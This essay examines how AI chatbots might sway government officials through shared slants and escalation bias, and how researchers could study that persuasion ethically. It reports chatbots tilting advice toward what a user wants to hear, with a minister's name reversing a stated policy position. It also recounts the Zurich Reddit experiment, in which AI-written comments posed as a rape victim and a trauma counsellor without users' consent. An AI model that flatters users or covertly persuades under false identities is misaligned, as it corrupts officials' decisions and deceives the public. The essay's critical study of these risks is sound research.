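*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, an early foreign policy test from CSIS, tested several models on 400 scenarios, with more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some widely used models recommended escalating a crisis noticeably more often than others. All of them were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. They also strongly favored cooperation, particularly for the United States and Britain.

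The best response to a crisis can depend on a country's allies and military strength, so a difference between countries isn't necessarily a mistake. The models are also long out of date, so their particular leanings are weak evidence about today's models. The benchmark still suggests that people who choose a model can also be choosing a tendency in foreign policy, probably without knowing it.

Buying models from several companies may not solve the problem. Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC) describes a newer test of voting advice by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party. Hall and Miyazaki attribute this to the information the models could retrieve. If models from rival companies rely on the same sources, an outside group might influence all of them by changing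 what those sources contain.

A shared slant also reduces the benefit of asking several people. Suppose 20 departments each estimate the cost of a policy, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10%. If their errors are independent, the average of the 20 estimates has a typical error of 10 ÷ √20, or about 2.2%. If they all use one model that gives every estimate the same error, typically 5%, and each department's total error is still typically 10%, the average has a typical error of √(5² + (10² − 5²) ÷ 20), or about 5.4%. Checking the departments one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each is as accurate as before.

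Agreement between the departments would then look like confirmation. AlgorithmWatch's *Orientierungshilfe Chatbots und demokratische Entscheidungstragerinnen* (2026), the German version of its guidelines, warns that an apparent consensus may only reflect chatbots giving similar answers to similar prompts. An update could also change the slant everywhere at once. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist quoted in Tech Policy Press, worries that sudden model changes could alter government decisions.

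It is less certain how much slanted answers change the people who read them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges, such as selecting which facts to include, can add up to significant influence. Kalla's result gives reason to doubt this, at least for topics that come up rarely.

People may also be less critical of an AI than of a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with what they believed was either an AI or a person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. But an official may feel more need to argue about a budget than about exercise, and many officials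 already distrust machine advice.

### Advice tilted towards what the user wants

A model can also give different offices different answers because it tailors them to the user. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, analyse this mathematically. They assume that the AI has more information than the user about a fact that affects how well the user's choice turns out. The AI's goal combines accuracy with the user's perceived welfare, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

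Egorov and Sonin distinguish two kinds of user. Sophisticated users expect the tilt in the AI's messages and can correct for its predictable political part, but they still learn less because the messages depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both losses arise:

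message = a × truth + tilt + noise

Suppose a minister wants to know how many more jobs a subsidy would create than the official forecast predicts. The truth could differ from the forecast by 10,000 jobs either way (one standard deviation), and vague wording in the adviser's message adds noise of 5,000. An honest adviser has a = 1 and no tilt. After the minister hears the message and applies Bayes' rule, the remaining uncertainty is about 4,500 jobs.

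Suppose the adviser uses a = 0.5 and adds a tilt of 4,000 jobs because the minister likes the subsidy. A sophisticated minister subtracts the 4,000 but is left with an uncertainty of about 7,100 jobs, because the message now varies only half as much with the truth. A trusting minister treats the message as honest and gives it a weight of 0.8. If the official forecast was exactly right, this minister will overestimate the number of jobs by 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 on average. A trusting minister who dislikes the subsidy will underestimate it by 3,200. The two trusting ministers will therefore differ by 6,400 jobs on average, even though they consulted the same adviser.

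Officials trained to expect flattery would be misled less, but they would still lack the information that the adviser left out.

AlgorithmWatch's tests had similar results. Officials are sometimes advised to give a chatbot context, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. In some cases, changing the name reversed the policy position that the chatbot presented as based on the best available evidence. Egorov and Sonin's model would predict this if the name indicates what the user wants to hear. The reversals also fit experiments in which ordinary chatbots showed sycophancy. But the chatbot might have used the name to infer which policies were politically feasible, or the reversals might have been chance, since chatbots often give different answers to the same question.

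Some sensitivity to the user is reasonable, since which party suits a voter depends on what the voter wants. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that changing a voter's stance on one issue swung models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing details such as gender or region shifted them by only 0.5 to 7 points. A swing of 98 points over one issue seems excessive, even for advice that should reflect the voter's views. The evidence on whether a tax reduces smoking, however, does not depend on who the health minister is. An official could avoid part of the problem by asking about the evidence first and mentioning the minister only when it is time to write the briefing.

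Egorov and Sonin assume that the AI knows more than the user. This will often be false when specialists ask about their own subject, but it is more realistic when the user is a new minister or a specialist asking about another field.

### From a changed view to a decision

Hjort and colleagues provide direct evidence for premise 5 from Brazil. In one experiment, they found that mayors updated their beliefs after learning research results. In a second, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes. This made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Giving an official accurate information can therefore change what a government does, not only what the official says in a survey.

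The experiment's conditions were unusually favourable. Brazilian mayors control their municipalities' policies, the letters cost little, and few voters or party colleagues would object to them. The information was also true and came from researchers. An AI that gave mayors the same facts might have a similar effect, but the experiment is weaker evidence about an AI that urges a defence minister to cancel a submarine.

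A national decision usually involves rival advisers. A minister who accepts a chatbot's case for a tariff will probably hear the case against it from the finance ministry, importers or another minister. Costello and colleagues found that rebuttal can work well. It is harder, though, if nobody knows which argument persuaded the minister.

A chatbot's effect on a decision also depends on whose advice it replaces. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that chatbot use should be compared with whatever people would have done without one. A minister without a chatbot might have called a lobbyist, who also has a slant. Replacing that call with a fairly balanced chatbot could make the decision less biased, even if the chatbot persuaded the minister completely.

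Review of staff work is another obstacle. According to the Institute for Government, senior officials and ministers typically question how policy staff reached a recommendation, partly to bring out its trade-offs. An AI-written draft can hide those trade-offs by tacitly favouring some political principles. Reviewers need their own knowledge to notice this, and the Institute warns that AI is taking over the research and summarising that used to give junior officials that knowledge. A reviewer who asks the same model to check the draft may get the same slant. AlgorithmWatch found that governments often require "human oversight" without specifying how it would deal with such problems.

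Review of a chatbot's advice is even weaker when the minister consults it directly. The Institute for Government says that better-informed ministers can challenge their officials, which it sees as a benefit. It also warns that ministers could become attached to superficial talking points, making it harder for officials to give good advice.

Party and public pressure can stop even a fully persuaded politician from acting. A minister who privately comes to favour a carbon tax may still oppose it if the party promised never to introduce one. Pressure can also have the opposite effect, as the poll did on the staffers in Peez's sanctions experiment. If voters, journalists and lobbyists consult the same models as the minister, public pressure might reinforce the chatbot's advice.

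Finally, many decisions are collective. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and each member votes independently with a 50% chance of supporting a proposal. If a chatbot raises one member's chance to 55%, the proposal's chance of passing rises from 50% to only 51.9%, because that member's vote is decisive three times in eight. If all five members use the chatbot and each one's chance rises to 55%, the proposal's chance rises to 59.3%. Persuading a single member would have the same effect only if it raised that member's chance to about 75%. Committees therefore protect governments well against the persuasion of one official, but much less well against a slight slant in a tool that every member uses. They offer no protection where one person can decide alone, as some presidents can in a military crisis.

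## How influence on officials could be studied ethically

The most direct way to fill the gaps in this evidence would be to have an AI argue with serving officials and measure the effect. But an AI that persuaded them could change a policy. If a chatbot talked a participating trade minister out of a tariff, steelworkers who had never agreed to take part could lose their jobs. Experiments on the public mostly avoid this problem because one crowd worker's opinion of the minimum wage affects almost nobody else.

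### Why officials are unusual research subjects

The American Political Science Association's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, adopted in April 2020, covers research on public officials. Under this guidance, researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of political processes without the consent of the people they directly engage. A politician who takes part in an experiment is directly engaged, while the voters who live with the results are only indirectly engaged. Researchers should consider whether those voters need to consent too. Researchers cannot get consent from a whole country, so it is better to choose a design that keeps the experiment away from live decisions.

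APSA does not apply this principle to laboratory experiments in which informed volunteers change their opinions and later vote differently in a real election. This exemption is reasonable for voters, since each has one vote among millions, but it is a poor precedent for a minister, whose change of mind could decide a policy.

Officials' time also belongs to the public, and there are few officials to study. If researchers anger a parliament, its members may refuse to take part in any research for years. The results could also help people who want to manipulate officials. For example, if a study found that newly appointed ministers were twice as easy to persuade as experienced ones, a foreign embassy would know whom to approach.

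A counterargument is that officials' public role justifies scrutiny. APSA accepts that research may sometimes harm the reputations or job prospects of powerful people, who are accountable to the public in ways that private citizens are not. It also permits covert or deceptive research on them in some cases. This argument is strong for research that exposes how officials behave, but much weaker for research that changes what they do, because the public would then bear the harm.

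A better argument for experiments on persuasion is that if nobody publishes research on officials, ministries will have to write their rules on chatbots using evidence about crowd-workers. A foreign intelligence service, meanwhile, doesn't need an ethics committee's approval to test whether chatbots can sway diplomats. This argument justifies some research on officials, but not a secret experiment on a live decision if a safer design could answer most of the question.

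Until January 2019, American law let researchers ask their university's review board for an exemption when they studied public officials. The American Political Science Association opposed ending that exemption. Its removal left review boards with no regulatory basis for allowing harm to an official's reputation.

### Letters from invented constituents

Political scientists have used deception to study officials for years. In a typical audit experiment, they send officials the same request under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, then compare how often each name gets a reply. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* combined 41 experiments on how officials respond to constituents. Officials answered 53% of the messages, and senders from ethnic minorities were about 9 percentage points less likely to get an answer. The gap was about 5 points in an analysis that adjusted for differences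 between the studies.

Voters have good reason to want to know whether officials discriminate in whom they answer, but this would be hard to study without deception, because an official who knew about the test would probably answer everyone. Persuasion experiments have less need for deception. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference to how much it persuaded them.

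An experiment on officials can cause a serious dispute even when the messages it sends are harmless. In 2021, a team led by Rosie Campbell at King's College London sent British members of parliament (MPs) emails from invented constituents. When the team told the MPs about the experiment afterwards, as the university's ethics committee required, some complained bitterly that the researchers had deceived them and wasted their staff's time. The Speaker of the House of Commons wrote to the head of the university and to the research council that had paid for the study (John, Kim and Soto-Tamayo, 2023, *Using Citizen Voice to Evaluate Experiments on Politicians*).

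Researchers have since looked for less deceptive methods. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* compares audit designs by how much deception they involve. One option is to recruit real constituents to write the messages. *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?* (2021) argues that audits mislead officials about who is writing and why, and that they also create unnecessary work. It tests an alternative on the offices of American state legislators.

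Butler and Desposato, in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, suggest that researchers donate time or money to the communities their audits might affect. Researchers would commit to the donation before the study and provide proof of it when they publish. Having to donate would discourage excessively large studies and ones with little value. Compensation works well for wasted staff time, but no plausible donation could make up for a bad national policy.

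### AI-written letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University brought language models into this kind of research by sending 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of today's chatbots, wrote the others. They report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that reply rates differed by only about 2 percentage points overall and were virtually identical on gun control and health policy.

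The experiment was a good test of whether legislators' offices could spot mail written by an AI model of that period. It provides very little evidence about persuasion, because an office can reply politely to a letter without anyone there changing their mind.

The experiment took time away from public work. If each email took five minutes to handle (an invented figure), the total would be about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of work for one full-time employee. Many legislators were also dealing with the pandemic that year.

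Kreps and Kriner told all the legislators afterwards what the study was for and why it had involved deception, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Several wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. One said that constituents in a less affluent district "write like they talk", so the formal AI letters stood out. These replies gave other offices practical ways to detect false mail.

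Public accounts of such an experiment can also be inaccurate. The Intermountain's newspaper column *Probably needs to be a law* (2023) wrongly said that AI had generated all the messages. Its author had heard about the study from a West Virginia legislator. Researchers who study AI and politicians should expect some people to hear a more alarming version of what they did.

### Secret comments on Reddit

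The University of Zurich's experiment came closer to measuring persuasion, but it went much worse. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers used AI to write comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and the researchers didn't tell the forum's users or moderators.

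Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a separate AI guess users' age, race, gender and politics from their old posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes that AI's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

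The researchers argued that they had no alternative. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes their view that experiments with consent can't simulate how people behave when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them. This is a fair criticism of much of the research on the public. The weak effect of Kalla's hidden persuasion also suggests that the setting matters a great deal.

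The moderators said they would have refused permission, but APSA treats a likely refusal as a reason to seek consent. The moderators were not hostile to research, and one gave Retraction Watch a list of studies the forum had taken part in.

The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators say the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

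Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. A data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that the apparent profiling of users was a concern. The university at first defended publication because of the value of the findings, but the researchers decided not to publish. The forum's users had taken the risk for a study that produced only a draft, which reported that AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing views.

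In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst describes what an ethics committee should check before it lets researchers do without consent:

- The risks are no greater than those of daily life.
- No other scientific method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is valuable enough to justify the lack of consent.
- The researchers will inform participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data.
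- Whoever is responsible for the community has given permission.

A secret experiment on ministers would fail at least one of these tests, because other methods exist. It may also fail the test of daily risk. Lobbyists argue with ministers all the time, but the best AI systems already outperform champion debaters in writing, so a conversation with one may not be an ordinary risk. That test also covers risk to the participant, while the greater danger here is to people affected by the minister's decisions.

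### What officials and voters accept

In *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, Naurin and Öhberg (2019) found that Swedish politicians were slightly more concerned than citizens about six research practices. They asked 1,864 politicians and 3,755 citizens to rate the practices from 1 (very problematic) to 7 (completely unproblematic). The average was 3.49 for politicians and 3.70 for citizens. They were testing an assumption researchers often make, that politicians mind experiments less than other people do because they are used to hostile questions.

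Both groups objected less to experiments that randomly give people different information than to researchers who never analyse the data or never report the results. Researchers could meet those objections by completing the analysis and sending participants a summary of the results.

Naurin and Öhberg caution that trust in researchers is higher among Swedish politicians than among politicians in many other countries. Their participants had also volunteered for a research panel, so officials elsewhere may be less tolerant of such experiments. The survey asked about ordinary survey experiments, which impose much less on an official than a conversation with an AI designed to change the official's mind.

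Voters seem fairly accepting of experiments on politicians. After the dispute over the emails to MPs, John and colleagues showed 8,040 British adults one of seven scenarios. The six research scenarios averaged about 5.6 out of 7 for acceptability, while the seventh, in which a journalist posed as a constituent to get a story, averaged 4.7. About 60% of those who saw a research scenario said they would be glad for their own MP to be in the study. Acceptability did not differ detectably between scenarios in which the researchers invented the constituents, recruited real ones or got the MPs' agreement in advance.

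Only 34% to 48% of respondents in each group correctly identified the features of their scenario, although restricting the analysis to those people did not change its conclusions. An earlier American survey by Scott Desposato found that both citizens and scholars disliked deception and experiments without consent. More importantly, the British scenarios were about how MPs answer emails, and voters might be much less pleased to learn that researchers had tried to change their MP's vote.

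### Comparing the designs

Several designs could measure AI persuasion among officials without targeting a live decision.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Who it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officials discuss fictional or settled questions | Whether people in office respond as the public does | How they respond on questions they must decide | Officials, if their results leak |
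| Recently retired officials discuss current questions | How experience and expertise affect persuasion | The effect of holding power now | Retirees' reputations, and the public if retirees still advise ministers |
| Officials use an AI adviser in a war game | Whether advice changes a team's decisions | Whether players would decide the same way with lives at stake | Players, and the public if they apply a bad lesson later |
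| An AI argues for a policy with some officials and against it with others | How far arguments move officials in each direction | The effect of using a slanted tool for months | Individual officials, and the public if the policy is live |
| Researchers observe a tool that a ministry is already introducing | Effects on real work | How much of the effect is due to persuasion | Staff who can't easily refuse monitoring, and the public if the tool is slanted |

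Serving officials who consent are probably the best people to study first. Testing persuasion on a fictional trade dispute can't change a real tariff, but officials have no party line on it, so they could look easier to persuade than they are. They would bring more of their existing loyalties to a settled question, such as whether a pension reform from 20 years ago was a mistake.

Researchers could estimate how far AI would move officials on real questions by testing the public on both fictional and real questions, and officials only on fictional ones. Suppose the public moves 12 points on fictional questions and 9 on real ones, and officials move 6 on the fictional ones. If the ratio of real to fictional movement is the same for both groups, officials would move about 6 × 9 ÷ 12 = 4.5 points on real questions. If officials defend their real positions more strongly than the public does, that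 estimate is too high.

Retired officials can discuss current policy with less risk, and two panels of them have already judged machine-written briefing notes. Researchers should recruit officials who left office recently, because those who retired before chatbots became common may respond differently from those who used one at work last year. Researchers would also need to exclude anyone who still advises a minister.

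Researchers can run war games with experts. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president in a fictional crisis with China. The participants, who had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, gave informed consent, and a university ethics board approved the study.

One wargame experiment randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew and China's response after the weapon misfired. Only China's response detectably affected the players' choices. The experiment didn't test AI persuasion, but researchers could add an AI adviser to the same format and randomly vary what it recommends.

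In most of the other designs, researchers can also assign some officials to hear the case for a policy and others the case against it. If the two groups are the same size and the two cases are equally persuasive, the officials' average opinion should stay about the same. But a single committee could still hear only one side. If researchers flipped a coin for each member of a committee of five, this would happen once in 16 times on average. Researchers should therefore balance the sides within each committee, though even then a member with a decisive vote could change their mind.

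Observing officials who already use a chatbot adds no new influence, but they may differ from officials who choose not to use one. A ministry that plans to introduce a chatbot anyway could give it to teams in a random order, and researchers could compare the early teams with those still waiting. The American Political Science Association is generally more permissive about studying a third party's intervention than a researcher's own, but it warns that working with a partner does not transfer all the ethical responsibility to it. Staff should be able to keep their records out of the study without their manager finding out.

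OpenAI has used an even less risky method, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView posts instead of arguing with the forum's users. Researchers could similarly have a model respond to old parliamentary debates and ask retired officials to rate its arguments. Their ratings would show which arguments they find convincing, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

### How many officials an experiment needs

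An experiment that is too small wastes officials' time because it can't answer its question. For a comparison of two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number needed:

officials per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The spread is the residual standard deviation, which measures how much officials' final ratings vary after adjusting for their starting ratings.

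As an illustration, if the spread is 15 points on a 0 to 100 scale, researchers would need about 56 officials per group, or 112 in total, to detect an 8-point effect. To detect a 4-point difference between officials' response and the public's, they would need about 220 officials per group, or 440 in total, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. This assumes they already know the public's response precisely. If they estimated it from only 1,000 members of the public per group, they would need about 280 officials per group.

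The smaller experiment could show whether AI persuades officials at all, but detecting a moderate difference between officials and the public requires the larger one. About 36% of Denmark's city councillors took part in the experiment on elder care. At that rate, about 235 of Britain's 650 MPs would take part, which is enough for the smaller experiment but not the larger one. Real participation would probably be lower, and there are too few cabinet ministers for either experiment.

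Each official could discuss several unrelated questions, some with a persuasive AI and some with a neutral one. With four questions each, 28 officials would provide the 112 conversations in the smaller experiment, and 110 would provide the 440 in the larger one. This assumes that one conversation doesn't affect the next and that one official's answers are no more alike than answers from different officials. With fewer officials, the results would also depend more on who volunteers.

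War games have the opposite problem because teammates influence each other. If Lamparth and colleagues' 214 players had rated a policy privately, their ratings might still have been correlated within teams. With a correlation of 0.3 and an average of about 4.5 players per team, the sample would be equivalent to 214 ÷ (1 + 3.5 × 0.3) ≈ 105 independent people, almost enough to detect an 8-point effect. If the experiment measured only the 48 team decisions, with the same standard deviation of 15 points, it could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more.

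### Consent and accuracy

Officials can give meaningful consent without knowing every detail. Researchers could tell them that an AI may make mistakes and may argue for an assigned position, without saying which one. To study hidden slant, researchers could ask officials to consent in advance to a fictional exercise in which an assistant may favour one side. The American Political Science Association (APSA) counts withholding such information as deception if researchers intend to mislead participants, so researchers would then need to justify it and explain it to participants afterwards.

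Consent must also be voluntary. A junior civil servant may feel unable to refuse if the invitation comes from the head of the department. Researchers should therefore recruit participants directly and never share refusals or individual responses with managers.

The AI should make only accurate claims. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people took part in policy discussions involving AI agents, and the researchers told the agents to remain honest and non-deceptive because humans were participating. An instruction alone isn't enough in a study of officials, because models told to persuade with facts still make false claims. Researchers could restrict the AI to a file of facts that specialists have checked, and have a second system block any other factual claim before the official sees it.

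Requiring the AI to be honest would probably make it less persuasive, as it did when Costello and colleagues' model argued for conspiracy theories. An experiment with an honest AI would probably underestimate how persuasive a dishonest one could be when arguing for a false claim. That is acceptable because researchers already have evidence about false claims from studies of the public and don't need to mislead a minister to get more.

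### Correction, review and publication

Researchers should debrief officials the same day. They could show each official any errors in the conversation and the best case for the other side, then measure their view again. The debriefing should correct false beliefs without undoing anything true the official learned. Costello and colleagues' correction pushed belief below its starting level, so a clumsy debriefing could itself bias an official.

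Some influence on officials may remain after a study ends. If the effect faded as it did for the public in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, an 8-point shift would shrink to a little over 1 point after several months. Researchers should therefore avoid questions that participants are likely to decide within the next year.

Ordinary ethics committees may not be suited to this work. Good Authority's *How to make field experiments more ethical* argues that formal reviews focus on the people in a study and can miss its wider harms and benefits. Reviewers of studies on officials should include a security specialist, people from rival parties and a representative of the affected public. Their decisions should be binding, unlike those of the Zurich committee. Any change to what the AI may say should require their approval, and they should be able to stop the experiment.

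Records of which officials changed their minds, and after which arguments, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. APSA warns that hackers, courts and freedom of information requests can expose research data. Removing names may not hide who answered when a country has only one ambassador in a particular capital. Researchers should delete the link between names and answers once the follow-up is complete.

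Lamparth and colleagues released their data, code and materials, except for information that would violate players' privacy. Researchers running a persuasion experiment should also withhold the transcripts, the AI's detailed instructions and any breakdown showing which officials are easiest to influence. They could still publish the average effect, its uncertainty, the type of officials tested and the safeguards used. Independent researchers could check the analysis in a secure facility, which is slower than sharing the data openly but better than asking readers to trust unchecked results.

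Before the experiment, researchers should commit to reporting the average effect, whatever it is, so that secrecy can't be used to hide a disappointing result.
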